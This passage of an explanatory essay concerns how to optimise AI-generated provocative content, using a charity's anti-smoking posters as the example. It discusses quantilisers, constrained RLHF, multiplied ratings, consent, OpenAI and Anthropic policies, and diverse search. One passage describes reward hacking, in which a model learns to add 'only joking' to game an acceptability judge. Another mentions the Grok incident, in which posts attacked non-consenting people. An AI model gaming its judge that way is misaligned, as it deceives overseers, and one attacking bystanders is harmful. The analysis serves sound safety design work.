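The charity can also swap the two parts of the objective. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) does this for *steering vectors*, sets of numbers that push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Steering a model towards one trait can make it less safe in general. The method adjusts the vector to restore as much safety as possible while keeping the intended effect within a set tolerance of its original level. A tighter tolerance preserves more of the effect but recovers less safety. The researchers picked the smallest tolerance that restored safety to near its usual level.

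The equivalent brief for a poster is "at least this provocative, and otherwise as mild as you can make it". As before, the drafts' transgressiveness averages 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and the line is at 10. If the charity asks for the mildest draft that scores at least 8, the chosen draft crosses the line only when no draft scores between 8 and 10 and at least one scores above 10. With ten drafts, this happens about 5% of the time, and another 18% of the time no draft reaches 8. With a hundred drafts, the chosen draft crosses the line less than once in a million attempts.

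A larger search makes this objective safer, whereas it made "as provocative as possible" almost certain to fail. This advantage remains even if the scores contain some random error. If they have a standard error of 1, the winner of a very large search will score 8, and its true value will be above 10 about 0.4% of the time. The advantage is lost if the scorer consistently misses some kind of harm, because a search for the lowest harm score will favour drafts with that kind of harm. The charity also has to know what an 8 looks like, and it gives up anything that only a 9.5 could have achieved.

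### Two ratings, multiplied

Those two methods treat harm as something to limit. Benign violation theory suggests rewarding a draft for being acceptable as well as for breaking a norm. A judge gives each draft two ratings from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it breaks a norm and one for how acceptable it still seems, and the charity combines them.

| Draft | Violation | Benign | Sum, with violation counted double | Product |
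|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shocking | 9 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| Daring | 6 | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| Safe | 1 | 9 | 11 | 9 |

The weighted sum ranks the shocking draft first, while the product ranks the daring one first. This comparison is a little unfair to sums, since the daring draft would also come first in a sum with equal weights, by 12 to 10. But the shocking draft wins once violation counts for more than about 1.67 times as much as acceptability. In a product, doubling every violation rating doubles every total, so the order stays the same.

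Some drafts also can't win under a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose the daring draft had scored 4.5 on both ratings. With equal weights it gets 9, and the two extreme drafts get 10 each. Any other weights increase the lead of one of the extremes. The daring draft still has the highest product, 20.25 to 9.

The product's weakness is that it needs a meaningful zero. A draft rated 5 for violation and 4 for acceptability beats one rated 9 and 2, by 20 to 18. If the judge becomes more lenient and adds three points to every acceptability rating, the other draft wins by 45 to 35. The same change would never alter the order under a sum. Reward model scores therefore can't go straight into a product, because only the differences between them are meaningful. The share of people who answer yes to a question would be safer, since 0% means the same thing on every panel.

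If a panel rates the jokes, the charity should multiply each member's two ratings before averaging across the panel. If half the members rate a joke 10 for violation and 0 for acceptability, and the other half do the reverse, the joke should amuse nobody, but averaging first gives it a score of 25 instead of 0.

The evidence for this objective is that readers found stories funnier when they judged them both wrong and not wrong. It doesn't show what a model does when trained on the product. Acceptability may also be easy to fake. If adding "only joking" raises a judge model's acceptability rating, the model being trained will learn to add the phrase, just as a search could raise Larson's laughter score by adding "Haha!". The product also doesn't measure wit, so a feeble joke and a brilliant one can both score 36. A third rating for quality would help, but nearly all of the improvement in Larson's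 multiplied score came from the factors that were easiest to fix.

### Searching less hard

Instead of improving the score, the charity could use it less aggressively. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, announced one such design in *New paper* (2015). Its researcher Jessica Taylor was concerned about systems whose goals leave out things people care about, such as a system told to make money on the stock market but not to avoid causing a crash. Her alternative, the *quantiliser*, ranks the options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

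The appeal of a quantiliser is that it limits expected harm however wrong the score is. If a model would ordinarily write draft x with probability p(x), the quantiliser changes that probability to p(x)/q when x is in the top fraction q by score, and to zero otherwise. No draft becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm can't exceed 1/q times its ordinary level.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds for provocative posters. In the running example, 2.3% of drafts cross the line. If the scorer ranks drafts by transgressiveness, all of those drafts are in the top tenth, so a random pick from that tenth crosses the line 23% of the time. That is the highest rate the guarantee allows, and slightly higher than the rate with the best of ten. If the scorer only partly rewards transgression, the rate is lower. It would be about 5% with the correlation of 0.21 that Dogra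 and colleagues found between a judge's humour and toxicity labels.

The main benefit is that the risk stops growing with the number of drafts. The table includes the earlier calculation's filter, which catches 95% of violations.

| How the charity chooses | Winner crosses, 100 drafts | Winner crosses, 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Boldest draft | 90% | Almost 100% |
| Random draft from the boldest tenth | 23% | 23% |
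| Boldest draft that passes the filter | 11% | 68% |
| Random draft from the boldest tenth that passes the filter | 1.2% | 1.2% |

A filter and a quantiliser therefore work much better together than either does alone. However, the charity will now print the very best draft only by luck. It also has to choose q, and the guarantee depends on how rarely ordinary drafts cross the line. If the charity retrains its model on past winners until one draft in ten crosses the line, setting q to 0.1 no longer provides any guarantee.

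In 2023, Ted Moskovitz and colleagues proposed another way of stopping early, called constrained reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with a single reward model. In this version, researchers first train a model to maximise the reward without restraint, and compare its score along the way with a more trusted measure of quality to find the score at which the two diverge. They then train again, this time to reach that score while staying as close as possible to the original model.

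The method addresses overoptimisation directly, since it treats a high score as a target to reach but not exceed. But it needs the trusted measure. Researchers can use a second, better reward model for this, while the charity would have to test posters on real commuters at several stages of training, and again when the public's reactions changed.

### Whose permission

A smoker who downloads an app that promises to insult him into quitting has agreed to be insulted, but a commuter at a bus stop has not. A brief that states the setting and what the audience has agreed to can therefore change what counts as a transgression.

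*Antagonistic AI* (2024), by Alice Cai, Ian Arawjo and Elena Glassman, considers systems that are deliberately disagreeable, using techniques as harsh as humiliation. It argues that people can build them responsibly, and organises its advice around consent, context and framing. Users should opt in after a thorough briefing and have an easy emergency stop throughout. Designers should take into account the user's surroundings and state of mind. The framing should prepare users for how the AI will behave, as in a workshop project called the Coming Out Assistant, where the AI plays a homophobic person whose lines would be abuse without that framing.

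This advice comes from a design workshop and a literature review, so it doesn't show how well consent protects people in practice. Some of it is hard or impossible to carry out. A poster can't have an emergency stop, and the smoker may sign up in a confident mood but open the app on the evening he relapses, when the system may have no way to tell.

Permission also covers fewer people than it seems to. Someone who asks for jokes about his own baldness can't consent on behalf of a bald colleague. In the Grok incident, the posts attacked people who, unlike those in the thread, were not willing participants. A useful brief would name a joke's target as well as its audience: "for adults who have signed up, about their own smoking, and never about their families".

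### The rules that developers publish

Companies that sell language models have to write such permissions for millions of strangers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each rule a level of authority, which determines who can set it aside. Several rules in the October 2025 version matter for edgy requests.

| Rule | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|
| No hateful content aimed at protected groups, such as races or religions | Nobody |
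| No praise for violent extremism | Nobody |
| No erotica or extreme gore, except in artistic, scientific and similar contexts | OpenAI only |
| No gratuitous abuse of individuals | A user or developer who explicitly asks for it |
| No swearing | Anyone, even by implication, as in a request to talk like a realistic pirate |

Under these rules, the word "edgy" in a request might implicitly permit some swearing. Insults need an explicit instruction, and no wording would permit a slur aimed at somebody. When a short, balding professor asks for a roast, the approved reply mocks his height and hairline, and refusing is an error. When a user wants taunts to use against a gay boy at school, the model should decline and suggest jokes that put nobody down. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later changes to the document, up to August 2026, but none to these rules for adults.

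*SpecEval* (2025) notes that Anthropic also trains its Claude models on a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic's firm limits for customers are in its *Usage Policy*, which, unlike the Model Spec, governs what people do with the model. Anyone planning an edgy project still has to comply with it, and on some points it is stricter than the Model Spec. It forbids depicting sex acts, with no exception for art, so a script for the love scene in *The Lovers* could violate the policy but be acceptable under OpenAI's rule. The policy exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" from its ban on impersonation, but its bans on humiliating individuals and glorifying gore have no such exemption.

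The two companies also have different rules about mocking people's bodies. Anthropic forbids shaming people for their size or shape. OpenAI's list of protected groups doesn't mention weight, though it ends in "etc.", and its example of a roast is about a man's body. An anti-smoking poster that made fun of a fat smoker would clearly break Anthropic's policy, but OpenAI's rules might allow it if the user explicitly asked for it. DALL-E's pictures shifted towards this kind of joke when people asked for "funnier" ones.

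OpenAI acknowledges that words such as "gratuitous" and "glorify" leave much to the judge. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the spec to a constitution that needs case law. The spec includes sample replies, usually one good and one bad, often to a hard request close to an important boundary. The charity could likewise include the bloody but pointless posters that its director rejected as bad examples. OpenAI says it doesn't simply tell a capable model to be "helpful and safe" because intelligence can't settle which trade-offs people want, and a rule that short gives the public nothing specific to argue with.

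Models follow these rules most of the time. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own. The conversations were everyday ones, without attempts to trick the model, and the totals give trivial and serious clauses the same weight, so the results can't show how often a determined user would get past the ban on hateful content.

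The grader in the test had the whole Model Spec, which in theory was all it needed. Guo and Wolfe still wrote a short note for each conversation explaining what compliance would mean there, because the notes made the grading more accurate. Even a capable grader with a long specification did better when a person had thought about the case in advance.

### Letting a person choose from a varied set

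With all of these methods, the charity tries to decide how bold the winning poster should be before anyone sees a draft. It could instead have the model produce posters at several levels of boldness and let a person choose.

A plain request for twenty posters may bring twenty versions of the same one. *Quality-diversity* methods are designed to prevent this. One well-known example is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune described in 2015. The user chooses which features should vary and divides them into a grid, and the algorithm keeps the best candidate in each cell. The charity might use five levels of boldness and four themes: illness, money, family and the tobacco industry. From a thousand drafts, the algorithm would then keep up to twenty. At a minute each, the director could review these in 20 minutes, while all thousand would take nearly 17 hours.

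In the grid, each draft competes only with others of similar boldness, so a poster can't displace a milder one by being more shocking. More searching within a cell should produce better wording and clearer pictures. This largely removes the pressure towards the line, as long as the scorer puts drafts in the right cells. It might put a cruel but politely worded draft in the mildest row, but a person at least has a chance to notice it there before it goes to the printer.

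There is some evidence that the approach works for writing. In 2023 Herbie Bradley and colleagues ran a search of this kind in which language models both wrote and rated opinion pieces, stories and poems. It filled more of the grid with good texts than searches that ignored variety, and the models' ratings agreed reasonably well with people's. The study didn't cover offensive material, where agreement may be lower. In the *Cards Against Humanity* experiment, models matched a player's choice only slightly more often than chance, which is a reason to have a model fill the grid and a person make the final choice.

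Staff who have grown used to shocking pictures are poorly suited to choosing among the drafts. A few commuters who haven't seen the drafts before would be better, though they can't tell whether a statistic is false. The arrangement also works only if the charity doesn't train its generator on people's choices, because that would make the choices another score to optimise.

### Asking for what the edginess was for

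Many people who ask for edgy work want something else that they expect edginess to bring. One way to find out is to ask whether they would gladly take a draft that achieves everything they hope for and offends nobody. If so, they can name the real aim and drop the word "edgy". The charity would take that draft, because it wants people to stop smoking.

The research on charity advertising supports this change, since surprise and interest had more effect than shock did. The objective "Show commuters something about smoking that they didn't know and will want to tell a friend" specifies surprise and interest directly. A search with this objective may still find a shocking poster, but only if the shock helps. The alternative, keeping the old request and adding a ban, hardly changed the measured toxicity of the jokes in Dogra and colleagues' test.

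Every substitute is also a proxy, however, and can go wrong. A search for attention may favour angry posts, a search for surprise may accept shuffled words, and a search for persuasion tends to bring in more false claims. The closer the charity's measure is to its real aim, the less room there is for such errors, but the more resources each measurement requires. Suppose one viewer in a thousand rings a helpline for quitting, and a better poster would raise that to 1.2 in a thousand. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the charity would have to show each poster to about 430,000 people. It could test two or three finalists this way, but not a thousand drafts.

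Some people would reject the inoffensive draft. A comedian writing for a late-night club may want to shock the audience as well as make it laugh, and people who came to be shocked would be disappointed by a clever but harmless joke. The professor who asks for a roast doesn't want constructive feedback. A cynical hero may need to stay cynical for a tragedy to work. Replacing edginess with insight or surprise in these cases ignores what the person asked for, and a system that did it routinely would be condescending and dull.

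But people who want edginess for its own sake rarely want as much of it as possible. The comedian hopes to be invited back, and the professor wants to laugh at the reply. Each has a level in mind, even if neither could put a number on it, so a brief that asks for the mildest draft above that level suits them better than one that asks for the maximum. They can set the level by pointing to an example and asking for something "about as rude as this one, and no crueller than it has to be".
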